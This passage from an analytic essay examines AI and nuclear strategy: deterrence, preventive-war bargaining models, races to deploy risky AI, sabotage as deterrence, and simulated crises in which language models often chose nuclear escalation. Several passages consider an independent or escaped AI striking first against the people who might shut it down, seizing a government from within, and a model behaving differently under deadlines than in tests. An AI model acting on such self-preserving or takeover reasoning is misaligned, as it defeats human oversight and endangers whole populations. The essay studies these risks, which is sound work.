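But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction Pimpale predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A few cheap decoys would then restore the missile's advantage. Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic on the figures he gives for two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free and left the rest unchanged, costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. Pimpale expects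 further savings because some of the remaining money pays for engineers, and because the price of bought parts includes their makers' research. Those savings would have to be very large to bring the total reduction to tenfold.

The attacker's lead would also have to last until it had built everything. American models have recently led Chinese ones by an average of seven months, and the United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation until 2028. A rival would probably obtain similar AI and reduce its own costs long before the attacker had finished. Pimpale's case is more plausible if the leader also has many more chips and factories, since rivals can't match those quickly.

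His proposal would take many years and be hard to hide. A lagging state could respond by building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI or negotiating limits. Pimpale doubts that a leader would agree to limits that benefited only its rival.

### The dilemma

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. In their view, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, states will take desperate measures to preserve their ability to retaliate, which will put everyone in danger, whoever wins.

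Such measures might include giving more officers authority to launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter. That threat is less convincing, because predictions of nuclear winter depend mainly on soot from burning cities. The first two measures are more realistic, and both would make accidental war more likely.

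The dilemma is a good argument against expecting a safe victory, but its second half assumes that rivals see the threat coming. If one state secretly became able to disarm another, the weaker state would have no reason to take dangerous precautions until it was too late. A leader who thought this could happen might still want to race.

Deterrence could also remain intact but protect less than a state wants. Goldstein and Salib accept that the winner of the AI race might win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers fight through other countries and by custom don't use nuclear weapons. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

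### Power without a first strike

A state with superior AI might gain a great deal without disabling a rival's arsenal. Fearon expects early users of AI on the battlefield to seize or hold territory that isn't vital to a nuclear power, much as Azerbaijan used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He doubts that economic superiority would achieve much more than this against a nuclear state. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, according to 80,000 Hours, but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

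Only nine states have nuclear weapons. An AI power could use trade, aid and conventional force to gain influence over most non-nuclear states, except where a nuclear power was willing to protect them. The remaining nuclear states might be safe from invasion but have little say in how the rest of the world was run. That would fall short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes, though the difference might be small for people outside the nuclear states.

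Being able to destroy even part of a rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike could also strengthen a state's threats. Winter-Levy described a long-running disagreement about whether such a capability matters. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

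In Fearon's auction, this disagreement can determine which side backs down. Suppose AI reduced the attacker's expected losses in a nuclear war from 100 to 10, while the dispute was still worth 1 to the attacker and 5 to the defender. The attacker would now accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10 per cent, while the defender, whose losses would still be 100, would accept only 5 per cent. The defender would back down first, even though it could still destroy several of the attacker's cities. This result depends on the attacker believing the lower estimate and the defender believing that the attacker does.

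### A modest AI and an existing arsenal

As Turchin noted, an AI doesn't have to invent weapons if its owner already has nuclear ones. Suppose a nuclear power trained a narrow AI to choose targets and timing, as AlphaZero learned to choose chess moves. Many companies might be able to build such a program, but only a large nuclear power could use it. The advantage would come from combining an ordinary AI with a large nuclear arsenal, and might last only until a rival did the same.

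To give its owner a decisive advantage in a nuclear war, the AI would have to find a plan that prevented retaliation, and such a plan might not exist with the forces available. If the AI were 1,000 Elo points better than human planners, its odds of beating them in a simulated nuclear war would be about 316 to 1. But it could win nearly every simulation and still lose twenty cities each time. The comparison with chess therefore overstates how useful the AI's planning would be, because a chess win counts the same however many pieces the winner loses.

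AI combined with existing intelligence systems is more worrying, and requires neither recursive self-improvement nor new factories. A large state already has satellites, undersea microphones, spies and access to some of its enemies' networks. A mildly superintelligent AI could examine all this material together, find patterns that separate agencies had missed, and guide existing missiles to mobile launchers more quickly. It might also find an unknown flaw shared by several command systems.

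A disarming first strike might succeed against a small or badly protected arsenal. A state with 20 warheads at a few known bases is much more vulnerable than one with hundreds on submarines and trucks. If each of the 20 warheads independently had a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the attacker would have about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. Most leaders would still consider an 18 per cent chance of losing a city far too high, but missile defence might stop one or two warheads.

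Disarming a major nuclear power would take much more than designing new technology. A mildly superintelligent AI might design a sensor that could detect submarines, but it would still have to wait for people to build thousands of them and place them in the oceans, including in waters the enemy patrols. A missile shield would also need an enormous manufacturing effort. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even at a tenth of the price, that system would cost $350 billion.

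More intelligence would help least with uncertainty about retaliation. An AI can examine all the evidence and still not know whether it has missed a submarine, whether a captured code is bait or whether a commander will obey written orders from a prime minister who has died. It also can't make its owner willing to act. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know the location of every Chinese weapon, and attack on that basis. AI could still do harm if it were only thought to be reliable at finding submarines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general John Shanahan warns that this belief could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

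An independent AI has no cities to lose, so the threat of nuclear retaliation would not deter it in the same way as a government. The retaliation would probably fall on whichever country seemed responsible. A nuclear war could destroy the power stations and factories the AI needs, but an AI that expected its makers to shut it down might have little to lose.

A second-strike capability also does not protect against a takeover from within, because a state can't use its missiles to free its own capital. An independent AI that gained control of a nuclear power's government would avoid that country's deterrent. It would still face the other eight nuclear states, whose submarines would be as hard for it to find as for any human government.

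## Arms races and preventive attack

The argument's fifth premise is that rivals who expect AI to give one of them a dominant position may go to war before that happens. A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A state can make such an attack even if it is wrong about what AI will do.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they might fail. States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

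Private information can leave both sides too confident. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting, whoever won. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from war, and no division of 10 can give both 6. AI could make such disagreements about who would win more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

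The commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose that two states are dividing ten periods of some benefit, each worth 1. A war now would decide who gets all ten. It would cost each side 1, and the odds are even, so either state can expect

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

from attacking. Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent after the first period. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer its rival the whole of the first period, which is worth 1. But over the remaining nine periods the rising state could get 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves 1.9 for the weakening state, which can therefore get at most 2.9 by waiting. It does better to attack now.

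Both states lose from this, because war leaves them 8 to share instead of 10. They would both prefer an agreement to split every period equally, but the rising state would have no reason to keep it once its odds of winning had improved.

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Weakening state gets by attacking | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
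| 60% | 1 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 90%, reached in four steps of 10 points | 1 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 5 | 0 | 6.9 |

If q is the rising state's later chance of winning after a single jump, and c is the cost of war to each side, the weakening state has a motive to attack when

q > (5 + 2c) / 9.

When c is 1, the threshold is about 78 per cent. When c is 2, it is 100 per cent, so even certain defeat later would not justify attacking now.

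Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism leads to both preventive war and pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applied Fearon's account to superintelligence. It concluded that both of his causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

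*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions in Fearon's account are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. States often rise and decline without fighting, so a shift in power caused by AI would make war more likely but not inevitable.

### What a mild advantage changes

A mildly superintelligent AI would probably shift the odds less than a vastly superior one, perhaps too little to justify an attack. It would probably also shift them more slowly. In the third row of the table, where the shift is gradual, the rising state ends up just as strong as in the first row, but it can compensate its rival for each small loss before the next one occurs.

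The main exception is a single crucial capability that arrives suddenly, such as the ability to track submarines, because it could collapse a rival's position in one step.

The cost of war also discourages nuclear powers from fighting, since leaders would have little motive to launch an attack they expected to end in all-out nuclear war. But they might expect to keep the conflict small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state could attack data centres and chip factories with hacking or conventional weapons, hoping to set a rival back without starting a nuclear war. If all-out war costs 5, and a limited attack has a 10 per cent chance of leading to it, the expected cost of escalation is only 0.5. A limited attack might achieve less than all-out war, but fear of the cost would deter leaders much less.

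The same reasoning applies to an independent AI and the people who might shut it down. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, each could have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. An escaped AI that cannot improve itself is the weakening side, because its makers' models keep getting better. It may also lose little by fighting. If it lost nothing and people lost 1, the threshold in the example would fall from 78 to 67 per cent. People could promise to leave the AI alone, but it would have no reason to believe they would keep that promise once they were able to remove the AI.

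### Belief, ambiguity and haste

In a chapter on preventing such attacks, part of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how fast it is really approaching or what it will do. He defines artificial general intelligence as capable of improving itself, so he is describing a stronger AI than the one in this scenario. But a rival would respond to what it thought an AI could do. If a company advertised a mildly superintelligent system as all-powerful, foreign governments might react as if it were.

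Mueller doubts that such fears would often lead to war. Leaders would need a new motive for using force, and would also have to decide that force was better than the alternatives. Wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, and leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. His counterexample is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. An American embargo had cut off most of Japan's oil, and its leaders expected the naval balance to get worse every year. They had reason to think that waiting would weaken Japan, but attacking turned out far worse than waiting.

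China's leaders might not see their position that way. Mueller suggests they could let American companies take the lead, copy the results and then put them to better use, in which case an attack would only destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private laboratory's AI.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI is harder to judge than nuclear weapons because progress is hidden in data, private code and company computers. She therefore argues that a faster transition could be safer if governments could observe one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing each used. A very capable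 AI might then help both sides foresee how a crisis would unfold. On this view, an AI that remained mildly superintelligent for many years could be especially dangerous because it would prolong the ambiguity.

More openness would help with private information, but it would not solve the commitment problem. The two states in the example know each other's strength exactly and still fight. Clear evidence that a rival was about to pull ahead could even prompt an attack. Kreps also acknowledges that disclosing its progress might put a state at a disadvantage if its rival kept secrets, so governments may be least willing to be open when they are competing hardest.

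Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, considers speed the problem. In 2025 he predicted, in the same collection, that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build military contacts, but he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. If leaders believed they would soon be unable to stop a rival, they might attack on incomplete information.

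Brundage also argues that competition leads companies to neglect safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies used to sometimes hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they reported outside testing that lasted days or weeks.

Brundage and Kreps disagree less than they first appear to. Kreps recommends speed only if it comes with openness, and Brundage wants states to agree on safety standards and check one another's compliance. The commitment problem supports Brundage's position on speed, because a gradual change gives states more chances to bargain. Kreps's argument is stronger if war would come mainly from a state wrongly believing that its rival was pulling ahead.

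### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to develop superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the premise that advocates of a race usually rely on, that the first country to develop superintelligence will dominate its rivals. But if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and other governments knew this, they would see the leading project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.

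A state could avoid a preventive attack on its AI project in three ways, all doubtful. Its rivals might not understand how important the project was, but then they would not be racing either. The state might keep the project secret, but the huge data centres would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they hoped to win the race themselves, but that requires a close race, which the state might lose.

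Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 1 and being left behind at 0. It should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. An agreement with good inspections could give it that confidence.

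The conclusion depends on ranking mutual restraint above racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman justify partly by the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. A mildly superintelligent AI seems easier to control. If that raised the value of racing alone to 5, each state would do better to race whatever its rival did, and trust would not help. But being left behind would also be less bad. If it were worth 2 instead of 0, a state would do better to hold back when its rival raced, because a mutual race is worth only 1. A mild advantage can therefore give a state more reason to race when its rival holds back, but less reason to race when its rival is already racing.

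### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion with a mathematical model of the last stage of a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that two states are close to deploying an AI worth V. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D, whoever deployed it. The state that does not deploy first still gets a share S of the value if all goes well. The two payoffs are

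leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both. When a state compares leading with following, that cost cancels out, and the state prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Deployment is worthwhile for the leader in its own right only if its payoff is positive, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state hurries to deploy an AI that it expects to do it more harm than good. Suppose that the chance of safety is 50 per cent, deployment costs 1, each state loses 20 in a disaster and the follower gains nothing from a safe AI. A state prefers to lead once the AI is worth more than 2, although it expects a net gain from deployment only above 22. If the AI is worth 10, the leader expects to lose 6, but it goes ahead because it would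 expect to lose 10 as the follower. If a disaster did twice as much harm, the race would not slow, but the AI would have to be worth more than 42, rather than 22, for the leader to expect a net gain.

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. A more destructive war therefore gives it a stronger reason to wait. Waiting doesn't provide that safety in the AI race, because the rival will deploy the same risky system.

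A state's belief that it is more cautious than its rival can make matters worse. If it thinks its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, deploying first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 2 (0.1 × 20). That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would want to deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing.

### Whether the follower loses everything

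Tan assumes that S is close to zero: the first state to deploy gains overwhelming superiority, and the other loses its power to act independently. He bases this partly on recursive self-improvement, which this scenario excludes. The follower's share makes a great difference to the result. With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds are:

| Follower's share | States prefer to lead if the AI is worth more than | Deployment pays the leader if the AI is worth more than |
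|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 22 |
| 25% | 4 | 29.3 |
| 40% | 10 | 36.7 |
| 45% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | Never | 44 |

A modest share for the follower changes little. If the share is 25 per cent, both states would still rush to deploy an AI worth 10. At 45 per cent they would not, but they would still rush to deploy one worth 30. With these numbers, the suicide region disappears only when the share reaches about 48 per cent.

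A follower could get close to that if it was only slightly behind. Suppose that the leader uses its AI for 120 months and that the follower gets an equally good one after seven months, the recent average gap between American and Chinese models. If the value builds up evenly, the follower's share is

113 / (120 + 113) ≈ 48.5 per cent.

This assumes that the leader does not use its seven months to stop the follower from catching up. If it can disarm the follower or shut down the follower's AI projects in that time, Tan's assumption is right. A race is therefore most dangerous when leaders think a short lead can produce a permanent advantage. A mild advantage is harder to make permanent, but a government that had been told otherwise might still behave as if S were zero.

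A disaster might also harm one side more than the other. An accident with a mildly superintelligent AI could do most of its damage in the country that deployed it. Suppose the leader would lose 10 more than the follower in a disaster. If the follower's share is zero, states would then prefer to lead only if the AI were worth more than 12, rather than 2.

Tan proposes to create the same effect by law. Developers would have to post a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. But removing the suicide region entirely would require a deposit of twice what the disaster would cost one state, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay this if the disaster was global. Tan also proposes a "windfall clause", a treaty under which the winner shares the gains. This would run into the commitment problem, since the winner could refuse to pay once it was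 dominant.

He thinks inspections would help at first by reassuring each side that the other was not close to deploying. Later, a lagging state might learn from them that it was about to lose, and might then deploy an unsafe AI in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

In a model by three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states decide whether to start racing, and cooperation is stable if the harm from an unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan contrasts this with his own model, in which two states are already racing and each expects the other to continue. Fear of disaster is therefore more likely to encourage cooperation before a race starts than after.

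### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of attack might also keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state would not try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Its rivals might secretly spoil the training of its models, and if that failed, they could attack its data centres.

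Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let a state overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. A mildly superintelligent AI is more likely to provide the lesser advantage, and rivals might not think preventing that is worth the risk of war.

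A threat of sabotage works only if states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and a spy agency flags 90 per cent of the real bids but also 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about 32 per cent of the flagged projects would be real bids. Telling them apart would be especially hard with mildly superintelligent AI, because a company could reach that level through a series of ordinary product releases, none of which stood out as the moment to strike.

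An attack might also achieve little. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is unclear whether hacking could stop a rival's programme. If a project runs at five sites and an attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all five is about 33 per cent. Once a model is finished, its owner can keep copies elsewhere, so destroying a data centre may deprive the owner of computing power but not of the AI. Sabotage could delay a project that depends on one enormous training run much more than one in which engineers are steadily improving an existing model.

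The other major difficulty is escalation. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, although one might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A mild AI would give no such signal, so a deliberate attack is less likely, but the threat of one is also less credible.

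Mueller adds that covert sabotage is hard to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker projects in exchange for damaging its rival's. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, which might start the larger war that both sides wanted to avoid.

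Past cases suggest that an open attack on a nuclear power's data centres is unlikely, although they are weaker evidence about secret sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, even though it was far stronger than both. Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

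### Whether the United States and China are racing

Many Americans say a race is already under way. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the US and Chinese governments are racing to superintelligence. Neither has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that both sides used in the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling powerful chips to China, and has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such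 a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying for competitive policies comes from technology companies, which may benefit from them.

This evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. American chip sales are public, and a government determined to win above all else would probably not have permitted them. China's public statements are much weaker evidence, because a state that was racing would have good reason to hide it. Chinese leaders might also begin to race if they came to believe the Americans already were.

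The scenario could occur even without a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that trying to keep a general technological advantage is different from racing to superintelligence. Companies competing for customers could produce a mildly superintelligent AI without any government planning it, and the armed forces could then adopt it. Other governments may not distinguish between a country's companies and its armed forces. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a game-playing program made by a private company, as a sign of American state power.

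War could instead begin over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In a crisis over the island, each side might also worry about losing the chip supply to the other, which would make compromise harder.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Two proposals for further cooperation would not require their governments to agree about who is ahead. Mueller recommends more talks on reducing risks and on uses of AI that would benefit both countries. He thinks the talks could help at least slightly by making the existing situation more acceptable to each side, and he warns against assuming that today's hostility will last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests joint research on safety, which might succeed even if efforts to limit AI failed.

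### Resilience

One way to make attacks on AI less tempting is to make them harder and less effective. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. They took the idea from the Cold War, when states stabilised their nuclear rivalry by protecting their forces so that they could survive an attack.

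The plan addresses two parts of the bargaining problem. Spreading AI work across many protected sites makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed. Better countermeasures make a rival's new weapon less decisive, which reduces the expected shift in power. In the earlier example, if countermeasures held the rising state's later chance of winning to 70 per cent instead of 90, its rival would no longer have a motive to attack. The plan suits a mild advantage because defenders would probably have more time to respond than in an intelligence explosion.

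Resilience has drawbacks, most of which a state must accept in advance. Mueller warns that duplicate sites and tighter security reduce efficiency, and that private companies may resist them. A determined attacker can also look for targets left unprotected. But most of these measures don't threaten anyone, so a rival has much less reason to fear a better-protected data centre than a new missile.

### Restraint

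A leading state could also try to convince others that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and examine how the United States might make such a promise credible. The United States could "tie its hands" by making a public commitment that would be damaging to break. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems, or change the rules on who may use the most powerful ones. More speculatively, it could adopt technical measures that made it difficult or impossible to overrun another state.

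Two problems make this difficult. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state that is about to dominate the world. The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A new president might not share the old one's restraint, and the same officials might become more ambitious once domination seemed possible.

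The bargaining example suggests how large the penalty would have to be. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the rising state can claim at least 7.1 of the remaining 9, which leaves its rival 1.1 short of what it could get by attacking. To prevent an attack, the rising state has to promise its rival a little more than 1.1 extra, which is less than its whole advantage, and face a penalty larger than that promised amount if it breaks its word. If its chance of winning rises only to 60 per cent, its rival has no reason to attack and no promise is necessary.

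Uncertainty also makes restraint easier. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. In the bargaining example, suppose the weakening state thinks the other side's odds may either jump to 90 per cent or stay even. It should attack only if it considers the jump at least 69 per cent likely. A rival that was 80 per cent sure of the first of the three things Patell and Guest list, and 80 per cent sure of each later one if the earlier ones held, would put the chance that all three are true at about 51 per cent. Even partial reassurance could keep that estimate below the level at which the rival would attack.

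If the advantage was temporary, the promise would only have to last until the rival caught up. A rival that expected to catch up in seven months would need to believe that the leader would hold back for those seven months, which is easier to believe than a promise that must bind every future American president. It might still worry that the leader would use the time to make its advantage permanent, for example by destroying the rival's chip factories. The most useful promises would therefore be promises not to attack a rival's nuclear forces or AI industry, because these attacks could turn a short lead into a long one.

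## War conducted by AI systems

AI systems may do much of the fighting in a war. States may fight each other with forces run largely by AI, independent AIs may fight one another over computers, money or influence, or an independent AI may fight humanity.

These three kinds of war differ in who could end them. Two governments can agree on a ceasefire and order their machines to observe it, if the machines still obey. Nobody controls independent AIs, and if they fight by hacking, people may not notice the war. An AI at war with humanity would have trouble finding anyone to make peace with, because no government can promise that all the others will leave the AI alone.

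### Two obedient AIs

Turchin was mainly concerned with war between states. He claimed that two AIs would drive a fast and unstable arms race even if both stayed loyal to their makers, and that each side could threaten the other with doomsday weapons. He also claimed that people would lose control as decisions became too fast and too complex to explain.

The claim about loyalty is sound, because an obedient AI does what its owner wants and the two owners want opposite things. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* goes further, arguing that any AI with worldwide goals, even benevolent ones, has a reason to gain power over its rivals and therefore to arm itself. An AI that only has to defend one border does not have this reason, although its owner might.

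The race would be less stable if rivals finished close together. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within a year, the second would succeed about eight hours after the first. They conceded that most AI teams are not trying to build general AI. With five serious developers, the average gap would be two months. They expected a team that learned of a rival's launch to launch its own AI before it was ready. They were writing about self-improving AI, but an army could rush an untested system into service for the same reason.

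Doomsday weapons don't require superhuman ability either. In 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn described a computer wired to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. He rejected the idea, largely because nobody could control such a machine once it was running. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of AI risks lists global blackmail using a doomsday weapon among the risks from "young AI", which is only slightly above human level.

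AI could make a threat to destroy the world more believable, because a president may be bluffing but a machine can be built to carry out the threat automatically. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A state that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack would gain little from a doomsday machine, so a state that is losing that ability is the most likely to acquire one. If a machine had a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance of a disaster within 30 years would be 26 per cent, or 45 per cent with two such machines.

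Turchin's claim about losing control combines two problems, the speed of decisions and their number. If an officer takes five minutes to approve an attack and the enemy's AI takes five seconds, the enemy makes 60 decisions for each of his. A headquarters with 100 such officers could review 1,200 decisions an hour. If its own AI made 60,000 an hour, the officers could review 2 per cent of them.

Commanders could keep some control by setting limits in advance, much as they give soldiers rules of engagement. They already do this with naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. But limits can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Patriot system was not intelligent, but its crews had little time to question it.

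Turchin and Denkenberger also warn of a "flash-crash-style AI war". In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down about 9 per cent, and they recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades, but missile strikes could not be reversed in this way.

The other problem is that an AI's plan might be too complex for its owner to follow, even with a week to study it. This would require an AI that plans better than a military staff, which a mildly superintelligent one might do. A commander could insist on a simpler plan, but might lose battles as a result.

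| Turchin's claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obedient AIs still drive an arms race | Rival owners |
| The race is fast and unstable | Small gaps between rivals and pressure to deploy early |
| Each side can threaten doomsday | Existing nuclear weapons, or a new weapon that AI helps design |
| Decisions become too fast for people | Speed and delegation |
| Decisions become too complex to explain | Planning ability above that of human staff |

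Most of the danger in a war between states therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence. People would probably lose control of individual engagements first and of war aims last. Even highly automated forces have to wait for ammunition and fuel, which gives leaders time to reconsider their larger decisions.

### Payne's simulated crises

If states delegated more than single engagements to AI, it would matter how readily AI escalates. Payne, of King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

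The two fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked actions from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

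At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which would hit targets such as major cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level and how often it beat the other models.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
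|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

The models rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7 per cent of choices. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of escalation only 14 to 18 per cent of the time, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses.

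GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns and then, as a deadline approached, chose a broad campaign of nuclear strikes. Payne suspects that safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, although he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. A test that found GPT-5.2 peaceful in a crisis without a deadline would have been badly misleading about its behaviour when time was short.

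### What the escalation was due to

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A strategic threat counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a player had a reason to use one. Both sides lost forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some scenarios also encouraged players to attack. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

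The game also included accidents. Once a player reached the nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents only ever escalated the conflict. It counts 46 accidents, which caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both wars resulted from accidents to GPT-5.2's actions, so its 14 per cent in the table reflects no deliberate choice of all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

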